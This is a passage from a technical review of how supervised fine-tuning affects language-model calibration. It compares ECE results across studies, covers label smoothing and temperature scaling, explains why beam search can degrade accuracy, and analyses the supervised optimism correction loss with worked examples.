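| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

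ECE rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest increase was for Gemma on GlobalMMLU after training on OpenHermes, where accuracy improved only from 32.6 to 37.2 per cent. If the model was overconfident in every bin after SFT, its average confidence was then about 69 per cent, compared with at most 38 per cent before. The pretrained model's low ECE was easy to achieve because its accuracy was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and a model that spreads its probability almost evenly over four options is nearly calibrated at that accuracy.

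The effect also appeared in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, SFT raised confidence but left accuracy about the same. This fits the explanation based on shift, because training on English conversations can make a model more confident without teaching it the answers to exam questions in Yoruba.

Later stages of training can add more overconfidence than SFT. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. ECE was 14.9 per cent after SFT, 25.1 per cent after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and 25.2 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The closest pretrained model they measured had an ECE of 9.5 per cent, but it was Llama 3 8B rather than Llama 3.1 8B, so the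 effect of SFT is less certain than that of DPO.

### Starting from a model that is already overconfident

Two studies from 2026 found that models were much better calibrated after SFT. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) compared SFT with GRPO by fine-tuning three Qwen3 models on 500 labelled examples per task. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on seven tasks, using the same data for each training method.

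| Model and test | Measure | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | 67.5% | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, CommonsenseQA | ECE | 29.9% | 7.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, average of seven tasks | ECE | 16.3% | 3.4% | 13.5% |

SFT had a lower ECE than both GRPO and the starting model in all of Yaldiz and colleagues' 12 combinations of model and test. Half of these tests used a dataset that the models hadn't trained on. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, SFT also raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, so confidence better separated correct answers from wrong ones. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809, and DPO lowered it to 0.785 even though DPO reduced ECE to 11.7 per cent.

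ECE fell slightly after GRPO mostly because accuracy rose; the model remained nearly certain of its answers. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Qwen3 1.7B's average confidence was 97.4 per cent before training, 98.1 per cent after GRPO and 75.9 per cent after SFT.

However, Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison doesn't cleanly separate SFT from reinforcement learning, because their SFT models answered straight away while their GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. Once a model has written "so the answer is B", the next token is obvious even if the reasoning is poor. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model switched to the new answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and was still almost certain. Confidence in the final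 token after reasoning is therefore mainly confidence about which answer the text has already reached. An SFT model trained to reason first might have the same problem.

Xie and colleagues' experiment avoids some of this difficulty. They measured the model's confidence when it judged its own answers to mathematics and open-ended trivia questions. Their SFT data included these judgements with the correct labels, so the model learned directly when "Yes" was the correct judgement. This is close to the ideal case for a proper scoring rule.

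They also tested whether better calibration was useful in practice. In one system, the model looked up documents for a trivia question only if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25 to only 31 per cent for the original model, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. For the SFT model, the share rose from 2 to 84 per cent. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT model looked up documents for 58 per cent of the questions and got 95 per cent of the accuracy gain from looking up documents for every question.

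### Reconciling the results

In the experiments with pretrained models, ECE started between 0.02 and 0.15, and SFT usually raised it. The Qwen3 experiments started with models that had already gone through later stages of training. Their ECE was much higher, and SFT lowered it in most cases to below 0.10. Yaldiz and colleagues call their starting models "base", which makes the two sets of results look more contradictory than they are.

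The training data also differed. The pretrained models learned from general conversations and were then tested on an exam, whereas the Qwen3 models learned mostly from correct answers to the kinds of questions in their test. SFT on correct labels should produce calibrated probabilities for similar questions, and here it did. This result doesn't show that another round of SFT on ordinary conversations would fix an overconfident chatbot.

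To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to fine-tune the same pretrained and reinforcement-trained models on both kinds of data.

### Calibration during training

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how SFT affects translation, question answering and mathematics, using six models and 12 confidence scores, for 216 combinations in total. Because translation quality is a matter of degree, the study uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks the quality of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are removed. A ratio of 1 means confidence ranks the answers perfectly by quality, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

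The ratio fell after SFT in 112 combinations and rose in 104, with 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises statistically significant. The study concludes that the direction of the change is unpredictable. But the near-even split may come largely from the fact that some scores rise with confidence and others fall. For BART, a small language model, the ratio for average token probability changed by +0.209 on translation, +0.626 on question answering and −0.467 on mathematics. For average token entropy, the changes were −0.208, −0.638 and +0.467.

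Entropy is high when a model is uncertain, so it should be reversed before it is used as a confidence score. The mirrored results suggest that it wasn't. In a separate test with Qwen 2.5 14B, the AUROC was 0.687 for token probability and 0.317 for token entropy. These add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if the two measures ranked answers similarly but in opposite directions. If entropy wasn't reversed, many of the 112 reported declines and 104 reported improvements were counted in the wrong direction. Average token probability, which needs no reversal, ranked answers better after SFT in 13 of 18 cases, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

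The evidence of instability doesn't depend on the signs. The ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, and the number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 combinations. A developer who checks confidence scores after the first epoch can't assume they will work equally well after the fifth.

Average token probability also tended to rise throughout training, whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, confidence rose without an improvement in quality in 44.9 per cent of the changes between epochs, and both rose in 8.3 per cent. Many answers in the larger group may have stayed the same, but we would expect repeated training on the same data to raise confidence in unchanged answers. Such a rise needn't affect the prediction-rejection ratio, which depends only on the order of the scores, so this study can't establish how overconfident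 the models became.

### Calibration over a whole answer

A model can predict the next token well in human text and still make mistakes when it generates a long answer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the average entropy of a model's generated text with its log loss on human text. The two should match. In the 70–30 example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.70, its entropy and log loss are both 0.611. If it gives A a probability of 0.90, its entropy falls to 0.325 and its log loss rises to 0.765, so it is overconfident.

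Pretrained models were underconfident. Their entropy was higher than their log loss, and the gap grew as they generated more text, probably because small errors led them into increasingly unfamiliar contexts. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up overconfident, with too little entropy. The size of this effect varied between model families. The human texts were Wikipedia articles, stories and code, which differ from a chatbot's usual answers, so some of the increase in log loss may reflect a change of style.

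Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) test SFT more directly in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on programming questions and measured its log loss on unseen examples from the same dataset. SFT preserved the model's performance on this measure, while RLVR raised the loss far above its starting value. But the longer the SFT model's own answers were, the more they differed from the reference answers. SFT can therefore keep next-token probabilities well calibrated on human prefixes without keeping them well calibrated on long generated answers. Searching for the most probable whole answer, as in beam search, adds further problems.

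### Label smoothing

Label smoothing discourages certainty by changing the target of the SFT loss. Instead of giving the demonstrated token all the weight, it spreads a share β evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary:

L = −Σ_k [ (1 − β) · 1[k is the demonstrated token] + β/K ] · log π(k|s)

With smoothing, the best prediction for a token k that appears in the data with frequency p_k is (1 − β)p_k + β/K. With only two tokens and β = 0.1, the 70–30 split becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B. An ideally fitted model was already calibrated to the demonstrators, so smoothing makes it slightly underconfident. Smoothing helps when a model would otherwise memorise its data, because the best prediction after a single demonstration of A is no longer a probability of 1.

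In their 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned several models with β = 0.1. These are their results on MMLU after SFT on Tulu3:

| Model | Accuracy without and with smoothing | ECE without and with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.600, 0.603 | 0.096, 0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.651, 0.646 | 0.050, 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.533, 0.531 | 0.341, 0.020 |

In the later multilingual study, smoothing reduced Gemma's ECE on GlobalMMLU from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly below the pretrained model's 0.051. Smoothing is a one-line change and hardly affects accuracy.

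The new target probabilities don't fully explain them. With a real vocabulary of perhaps 256,000 tokens, smoothing would give A about 0.63, B about 0.27 and all the other tokens a combined 0.10. If a test compares only A and B, their probabilities are again 0.70 and 0.30. Smoothing must also change how the model generalises. Huang and colleagues prove that the smoothing term is close to a penalty on the average gap between the highest logit and the rest, which could keep logits smaller on unfamiliar questions.

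Smoothing helped much less in Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this to a limit on how confident small models with large vocabularies can become. A small model calculates its logits from a short internal vector, which limits the gaps between logits for a given scale of weights and activations. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a gap of 10 between the top logit and every other one would give the top token a probability of only 0.15, while a gap of 20 would give it 0.9997. Smoothing can only worsen the calibration of a model that is already underconfident.

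This limit probably doesn't matter for most small models. Qwen3 1.7B also has a large vocabulary, yet Yaldiz and colleagues found that it gave its final answer token a probability above 0.99 in 97.6 per cent of samples. Gemma 2 2B has an even larger vocabulary and benefited most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's softcapping, a function that compresses large logits, but compression should make high confidence harder to reach. A simpler explanation is that smoothing helps a model in proportion to how overconfident it would otherwise be, though this doesn't explain why some small models are more overconfident than others.

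Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence after training by dividing all logits by the same number, τ. If a model gives A and B probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, a τ of 2.6 changes them to 0.70 and 0.30 without changing which is higher. Developers normally choose τ using labelled questions. Luo and colleagues instead choose τ so that the fine-tuned model's confidence matches that of a pretrained model, using only questions on which the two models choose the same answer. On medical exam questions, this reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent.

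### Training a model to state its confidence

Neither method directly teaches a model to write "70%" when it has a 70 per cent chance of being correct. Wang and colleagues introduced a method for this, CalibSFT, in September 2026. They first sampled answers from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5 per cent of the stated confidence values were below 0.5, although many of the answers were wrong.

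CalibSFT samples 50 answers to each training question and checks them. If q is the share of correct answers and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence target for that answer is

c = 0.5q + 0.5z

With 35 correct answers out of 50, q is 0.70, so correct answers get a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. The targets still average 0.70. Because 61 per cent of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1, the method then balances the dataset so that each confidence value appears equally often. It trains the model to write the target after every answer, but to imitate only the reasoning of correct answers.

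Wang and colleagues prove that these mixed targets preserve the correct optimum, which is q on average, under any strictly proper scoring rule applied to the stated number. But the training loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the text of the number. If a model can't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, that loss is lowest when the model writes "0.85" 70 per cent of the time and "0.35" 30 per cent of the time. The answers labelled with each number are then 70 per cent correct, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that CalibSFT produces calibrated statements, even before the balancing step changes the frequencies.

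The experiments were still encouraging. The table shows Qwen3 8B's averages on eight math tests, which resemble the training data, and eight general reasoning tests, which do not.

| Tests | Measure | Before | After CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Accuracy | 59.3% | 58.5% |
| Mathematics | ECE | 34.4% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | AUROC | 71.9% | 79.9% |
| General reasoning | Accuracy | 45.4% | 46.4% |
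| General reasoning | ECE | 46.9% | 25.5% |
| General reasoning | AUROC | 65.7% | 61.2% |

On general reasoning, the model's stated confidence moved closer to its accuracy on average but became less useful for telling which answers were correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) alone would not have shown this decline.

Wang and colleagues mainly intend CalibSFT as preparation for reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence. Policy gradients are weak for outputs that a model rarely produces, including confidence values. With their reward, if a model writes "95%" in 99 per cent of cases, the absolute gradients on all the values add up to at most 0.02, so the model learns very slowly to use any other number. SFT doesn't have this problem, because its gradients are largest for unlikely tokens. With one reinforcement learning method, starting from CalibSFT reduced the final ECE from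 14.5 to 8.6 per cent in mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 per cent in general reasoning.

### What the offline reading explains

Statistics alone can explain most of these results. SFT can calibrate a model on correctly labelled questions because its loss is a proper scoring rule, while memorisation and distribution shift can make the model overconfident elsewhere. Neither explanation uses future rewards or treats the logits as a Q-function.

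The measurements also can't show whether SFT inflates the soft value V, because ECE depends only on the model's probabilities, which don't determine V. A model is overconfident when the gaps between its logits are too large, regardless of the logits' overall level.

Over-optimism in reinforcement learning has a close statistical counterpart in fine-tuned models. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be correct, but a model's noisy estimates give 0.6 to one and 0.4 to the other at random. Each answer's estimate averages the correct 0.5, yet the model's preferred answer always has a confidence of 0.6 and is correct only half the time. Q-learning can pass such errors back to earlier states through its targets. SFT has no such targets, so the error arises only when someone selects the model's highest-probability answer.

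Reinforcement learning theory is more useful for comparing SFT with RLVR. It explains why a reward for correct answers favours certainty and why a policy gradient rarely teaches a model to use confidence levels it almost never writes. Both explanations follow from the training objectives and their gradients, and would hold even if the logits could not be interpreted as values.

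## Why can beam search make a fine-tuned model worse?

Beam search compares many partial answers and keeps the most probable ones. It usually finds a more probable answer than taking the most probable token at each step, but with some models that answer is wrong much more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overestimated Q-values. Their derivation relies on an assumption that SFT doesn't enforce, and machine translation researchers have offered several other explanations.

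### Beam search on a small tree

Suppose a model starts its answer to the Australia question with "The" or "Sydney". After "The" it writes "capital", "answer" or "city", and then always "is Canberra".

| First token | Second token | Total probability | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" (0.6) | "capital" (0.4) | 0.24 | −1.43 |
| "The" (0.6) | "answer" (0.3) | 0.18 | −1.71 |
| "The" (0.6) | "city" (0.3) | 0.18 | −1.71 |
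| "Sydney" (0.4) | end of answer (0.9) | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| "Sydney" (0.4) | a comma (0.1) | 0.04 | −3.22 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it writes "The capital is Canberra". Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both first tokens. It then extends each, ranks the five results by total log-probability and keeps the top two, which are the finished answer "Sydney" and the unfinished "The capital". Adding tokens can't raise an answer's probability, so the search returns "Sydney".

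The search has correctly found the most probable sequence, yet random samples from this model would name Canberra 60 per cent of the time. The search misses Canberra because its probability is split among three wordings. Greedy decoding avoids the mistake here because the probability of a prefix is the sum over all its completions, so the probability of "The" includes all three wordings.

These probabilities could all be accurate. If demonstrators wrote the answers in these proportions, a perfectly fitted model would behave the same way.

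### The over-optimism argument

Zhang and colleagues start from log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with the logits as Q. For the tokens a₀, …, a_T of a partial answer, they regroup the sum as

Σ_{t≤T} log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ_{t<T} [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] + Q(s_T,a_T) − V(s₀)

They then assume that every reward before the end of the answer is zero. With no discounting, the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1}), so all the brackets vanish and the total log-probability is

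Q(s_T,a_T) − V(s₀)

All candidates have the same prompt, so V(s₀) doesn't affect their order. On this account, beam search ranks partial answers by the Q-value of their latest token. If fine-tuning provided little supervision in a state, the Q-value there may be too high, and beam search will then prefer that path. Zhang and colleagues argue that greedy decoding is less affected, because an error matters only if it changes the top token at some step, whereas beam search compares whole sequences.

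The concern about maximising over noisy values comes from Q-learning. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified systematic overestimation as a main cause of failure when Q-learning uses approximators such as neural networks. Suppose five actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the five averages 1.16, and the largest of 50 would average 2.25. In a fine-tuned model, this maximisation happens only during the search.

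An inflated winning score doesn't necessarily mean that the wrong candidate won. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model one selection step with a single correct candidate, whose true quality is higher than that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. All scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The best wrong candidate's score then exceeds its true quality by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), and they predict that search will start to hurt when n exceeds

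n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If all errors have the same spread and the correct candidate is better on average, choosing the highest score is never worse than choosing at random from the same pool. For example, with five candidates and Δ = σ, the correct candidate has the highest score about 49 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick, even though n̂ is about 2.6, which would suggest that five candidates are too many.

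Search can do worse than chance if the errors in the scores are larger for wrong candidates. Suppose the correct answer has an exact score of 1, while the wrong ones have a true score of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Against five wrong answers, the correct one wins 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random pick. Against 50, it wins only 0.02 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a random pick. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which values are accurate on demonstrated paths and noisy elsewhere. Their mechanism is therefore possible in principle, provided that errors in the logits affect the scores that beam search compares.

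### Keeping the intermediate rewards

The assumption of zero intermediate reward describes the task that Zhang and colleagues have in mind, in which only a correct final answer earns anything. The logits of a fine-tuned model needn't obey it, because the SFT loss never compares Q(s,a) with V(s′). If we keep the implicit rewards, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′), the total log-probability is

Σ_{t≤T} log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ_{t≤T} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{T+1}) − V(s₀)

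So a partial answer's score is its implicit reward so far plus the soft value of the state it has reached. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same relation for preference-trained models, with an extra term for the reference model.

Suppose each logit in the Canberra tree equals the token's log-probability, which makes V zero in every state. For "The capital", the shortened formula gives ln 0.4 − 0 = −0.92, but the actual total is −1.43. The missing −0.51 is the implicit reward of "The".

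We can make the shortened formula correct by subtracting 0.51 from every logit in the state after "The". This lowers V there to −0.51, so the implicit reward of "The" becomes zero and the logit of "capital" becomes −1.43. The same correction works for any language model, because each state in the tree has only one predecessor and adding a constant to a state's logits doesn't change any probabilities. But Q(s_T,a_T) then equals the total log-probability plus V(s₀), so the claim that beam search picks the highest Q-value means only that it picks the most probable text.

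Raising every logit in a state by the same amount doesn't affect beam search either. If we add 10 to every logit in the state after "Sydney", the Q-value of ending the answer rises from −0.1 to 9.9, but V also rises by 10. The probability of ending therefore stays at 0.9, and beam search returns the same answers in the same order. An error in the logits affects the search only if it changes the differences between logits in the same state, and therefore the probabilities.

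The rest of the diagnosis is that fine-tuned models may give too much probability to continuations in states unlike their training data. This is easy to imagine because a softmax makes the next-token probabilities add up to 1 even after a serious mistake. If one continuation is obvious, adding it barely lowers the path's total probability. A bad path can therefore score well despite an unlikely token if many of its other tokens are near-certain. In 2019, Cohen and Beck found that wide beams often returned translations with an unlikely beginning and an almost deterministic remainder.

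### What happens to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of three pretrained Qwen models with greedy decoding and with beam search using five beams. They used problems from GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (competition maths) and GAOKAO-EN (Chinese university entrance questions in English).

| Pretrained model | GSM8K, greedy and beam | MATH-500, greedy and beam | GAOKAO-EN, greedy and beam |
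|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 48.7%, 56.1% | 23.6%, 25.6% | 15.8%, 19.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 77.0%, 51.5% | 45.0%, 40.8% | 41.8%, 31.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.3%, 58.7% | 54.6%, 8.8% | 47.3%, 33.0% |

Beam search helped the smallest model on every test and hurt the other two on every test. On MATH-500, the 7B model fell from 273 correct answers to 44, a loss of 45.8 points, while the 3B model lost only 4.2 points. This gap suggests that something specific to the 7B model's answers went wrong. The proposed explanation fits these results poorly. The paper attributes overestimation to limited supervision during fine-tuning, yet none of these models had gone through the paper's fine-tuning. If noisy values were the whole problem, we might also expect the weakest model to suffer most, although it belongs to an older model family, so the comparison isn't clean.

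Rafailov and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries of 256 test posts with ones that people had preferred. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent, but with more beams the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward. That interpretation makes more sense here than for SFT, because this model's probabilities reflect people's judgements of good and bad summaries. Searching for more probable summaries can therefore find better ones at first, but later find ones that the model rates highly by mistake.

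Dalal and colleagues tested probability as a search score more directly. They ran beam search over whole reasoning steps on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One version scored each candidate by its perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token. The other used scores from a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge whether a reasoning step is correct.

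| Model | Perplexity, width 1 and width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 and width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3%, 71.4% | 71.7%, 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7%, 54.3% | 59.2%, 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4%, 38.5% | 42.3%, 51.2% |

The same search procedure helped with one score but not with the other, so the choice of score matters a great deal. The declines are less certain than this contrast. Llama, for example, fell by 5.4 points at width 4, where its standard error was 3.4 points. In one biology subject, the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3 per cent of 2,770 selections by perplexity. In one of these close selections, a path to the right answer lost by 0.009.

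Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that single-sample decoding got right and the widest search got wrong. In all 25, the wrong path had the better perplexity score. This is weak evidence of overestimation, because a search that selects by perplexity will usually end with a better perplexity score whether or not its answer is right.

When the score is good, keeping several partial answers can help a lot on long problems. If each step is correct 80 per cent of the time, only about 1 per cent of independently sampled 20-step solutions are correct throughout. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports simulations with this per-step success rate and a slightly noisy reward model. Methods that sample complete answers got much worse as solutions grew longer, while beam methods remained accurate.

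### The preference for short answers

Machine translation researchers knew about this problem long before anyone read logits as Q-values. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight language pairs and found that quality almost always fell beyond some beam width, from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. They identified shorter translations as the main cause. Dividing each score by the translation's length improved the best quality in five of the eight pairs, but very wide beams still did worse. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named the problem and found that a better rule for when to stop searching added 0.9 BLEU to the length-normalised method.

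Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.97 has a total probability of 0.0023. If the model would give a particular guess without any working once in 200 attempts, that guess has a probability of 0.005, so a wide enough beam will find it and rank it above the solution.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation under their model for every sentence in an English–German test set of 2,169 sentences. A partial translation's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so they could discard any that was already less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

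| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model assigned the highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search worked well because it failed to find these translations.

Stahlberg and Byrne then used about half of the test set to isolate the effect of length. Exact search scored 27.2 and ten-beam search scored 37.0. When they forced exact search to produce translations of the same length as the beam's, it also scored 37.0, so length accounts for the whole gap in that experiment. Exact search with length-normalised scores reached 36.4.

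A bias toward short answers may well contribute to the Qwen results, since mathematical solutions are long and a model can skip the working. But it can't explain everything, because Rafailov and colleagues' summaries grew longer with more beams, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it has no built-in penalty for longer answers.

### The most probable answer can be unrepresentative

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, defend the trained model and criticise searching for its most probable output. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for German, Sinhala and Nepali, each paired with English. On text like the training data, the samples were fairly close to human translations in length and word statistics, while beam search usually produced shorter text with less typical wording. On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, which differed from the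 training data, the beam search translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 4.8 to 8.4 per cent of sentences, so the search usually returned text that the model rarely produces when sampled.

A low probability alone doesn't make the most probable answer bad. If a sentence has 1,000 equally good translations with a probability of 0.001 each, whichever one the search picks will be fine. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, not just its most probable output. It also examines what makes that output bad and whether searching for probable text can still be useful. One possible cause is noise in the training data. Suppose 1 in 1,000 demonstrations is blank by mistake, and the rest are spread evenly over 10,000 good translations. A perfectly fitted model gives the blank a probability of 0.001 and each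 good translation just under 0.0001. The blank is therefore the most probable output, even though 99.9 per cent of the demonstrations are good.

This example and the Canberra tree show that beam search can fail without any overestimation. To fix this, we would need to change how we choose an answer. Eikema and Aziz tested minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples several answers and picks the one most similar to the others on average. With 30 samples and METEOR, a measure of similarity between translations, it scored 26.0 to beam search's 24.3 on the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, but 34.4 to beam search's 37.1 on German. If only an exact match counts as similar, the ideal version of this method chooses the most probable answer, as a policy does under the exact-match reward. For a maths problem, we can instead count two solutions as similar if they reach the same result. The method then becomes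 a majority vote, which would choose Canberra in the tree.

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, ask the opposite question: why do narrow beams work so well? They define a token's surprisal as its negative log-probability and subtract a penalty from each answer's total log-probability:

λ Σ_t (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that step)²

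As λ grows, the best-scoring answer approaches the greedy one, and a similar penalty on sets of answers reproduces beam search. In the tree, "Sydney" has a surprisal 0.405 above that of "The", so its penalty is 0.164λ, while "The capital is Canberra" has no penalty and scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.5. A narrow beam likewise tends to drop a path that starts with an unlikely token before later near-certain tokens can compensate.

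On 1,000 English–French sentences, ordinary beam search scored 36.42 BLEU with 5 beams, 32.83 with 100 and 14.66 with 500. With penalties of this kind or with length normalisation, it still scored at least 35.1 with 500 beams. Meister and colleagues suggest that narrow beams work because people prefer text whose surprisal is evenly spread. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that such penalties stop the search from reaching bad outputs to which the model gives high probability.

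### Exposure bias and prompt format

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the prefixes in the demonstrations a model is trained on and the prefixes it writes itself. It also affects greedy decoding and random sampling, so it can explain why beam search gives worse output only if beam search leads to text that is less familiar to the model than theirs. Eikema and Aziz argue that it does, because the statistics of beam search outputs differ from those of the data.

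Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises in pretrained models' longer texts, which complicates this explanation. Qwen2.5 models showed the same rise, and larger models did hardly better on Wikipedia articles and stories. But when a model spreads its probability widely, each further token lowers the path's score sharply, so beam search should tend to avoid such paths. The dangerous paths are those where the model gives wrong tokens nearly all the probability, as when it repeats a phrase.

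Prompt format may matter as much as any of these causes for the Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues tried two templates, one with special chat markers and one with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels. They used whichever worked better for each SFT model, and the same one for SOC, but they don't describe how they chose a template for the pretrained models. The chat template also includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, while its worked examples end with phrases such as "The answer is 6". Beam search could produce a different format from greedy decoding, or keep writing new questions after solving the first, and an automatic grader might then miss a correct answer.

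### Tests that would separate the explanations

The first check is to compare the total log-probabilities of the greedy and beam answers. If the greedy answer is more probable, either beam search made a search error or the software ranks answers by something else, such as a length-normalised score. If the wrong beam answer is more probable, further experiments could narrow down the cause.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
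|---|---|---|
| Over-optimism | Sample many completions from prefixes that the beam keeps | Unfamiliar prefixes succeed less often than familiar ones of equal probability |
| Short answers | Force the beam answer to match the greedy answer's length | Most of the lost accuracy returns |
| Unrepresentative answer | Sample many solutions and count their final results | The most common result is correct, although the beam's is wrong |
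| Exposure bias | Start both searches from equally long demonstrated and model-written prefixes | Beams hurt much more after the model-written prefixes |
| Prompt format | Run both templates and have people read the answers marked wrong | Accuracy depends on the template, or the grader missed correct answers |

More than one test could come out positive for the same model. The over-optimism test needs particular care because a prefix's success rate isn't the same as its probability. In the Canberra tree, "The" always leads to a correct answer and "Sydney" never does, yet both probabilities match the demonstrations exactly. Researchers would also have to compare the model's probabilities with how often demonstrators continue the same prefixes in each way. Without that comparison, they couldn't rule out that a low success rate came from an accurate model of poor or varied demonstrations.

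## Does supervised optimism correction correct overconfidence?

Supervised optimism correction (SOC) is unlikely to make a model less overconfident, because its added loss, which has no minimum, usually makes the model more confident in whatever it already rates most likely. Nobody seems to have measured SOC's effect on overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues, who published the method in the July 2025 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, designed it to fix beam search, which they believed favoured paths with inflated Q-values. Beam search did improve in their experiments, sometimes by a large margin.

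### The added loss

For each state s in the demonstrations, SOC adds −λV(s) to the SFT loss, where λ is a positive setting. With the logits read as Q, the SFT loss for a demonstrated token a\* is V(s) − Q(s,a\*), so the total is

L = (1 − λ)V(s) − Q(s,a\*)

The SFT loss is the conservative penalty from CQL, which lowers Q-values by penalizing V(s). SOC weakens this effect by multiplying the V(s) term by 1 − λ.

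The derivative of V(s) with respect to the logit of token a is π(a|s). A gradient step of size 1 therefore changes each logit by

1[a = a\*] − (1 − λ)π(a|s)

This is the SFT push plus λπ(a|s). The added term doesn't depend on which token the demonstrator wrote. It raises every logit in the state, and it raises the most probable token's logit the most, whether or not that token is correct.

Here is one step with λ = 0.2 in two states, each with three tokens. (The value of λ is only for illustration.)

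| Token | Probability | SFT push | SOC push | Probability after SFT | Probability after SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.6 | +0.40 | +0.52 | 0.741 | 0.755 |
| Rival | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.184 | 0.176 |
| Rival | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| | | | | | |
| Demonstrated | 0.1 | +0.90 | +0.92 | 0.308 | 0.292 |
| Rival | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.48 | 0.413 | 0.433 |
| Rival | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.279 | 0.275 |

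SOC speeds up learning when the model already favours the demonstrated token and slows it down when the model gives that token a low probability. In the second case, the token's logit still rises slightly more than under SFT, but the leading rival's logit falls much less, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

To first order, the added term changes the log-probability of the demonstrated token by

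λ · [ π(a\*|s) − Σ_b π(b|s)² ]

so SOC helps only if the token's probability exceeds the sum of squared probabilities, which is 0.46 in both states above. In the Canberra example, where the model starts out preferring "Sydney", one SOC step raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.245 to 0.535, compared with 0.551 for SFT.

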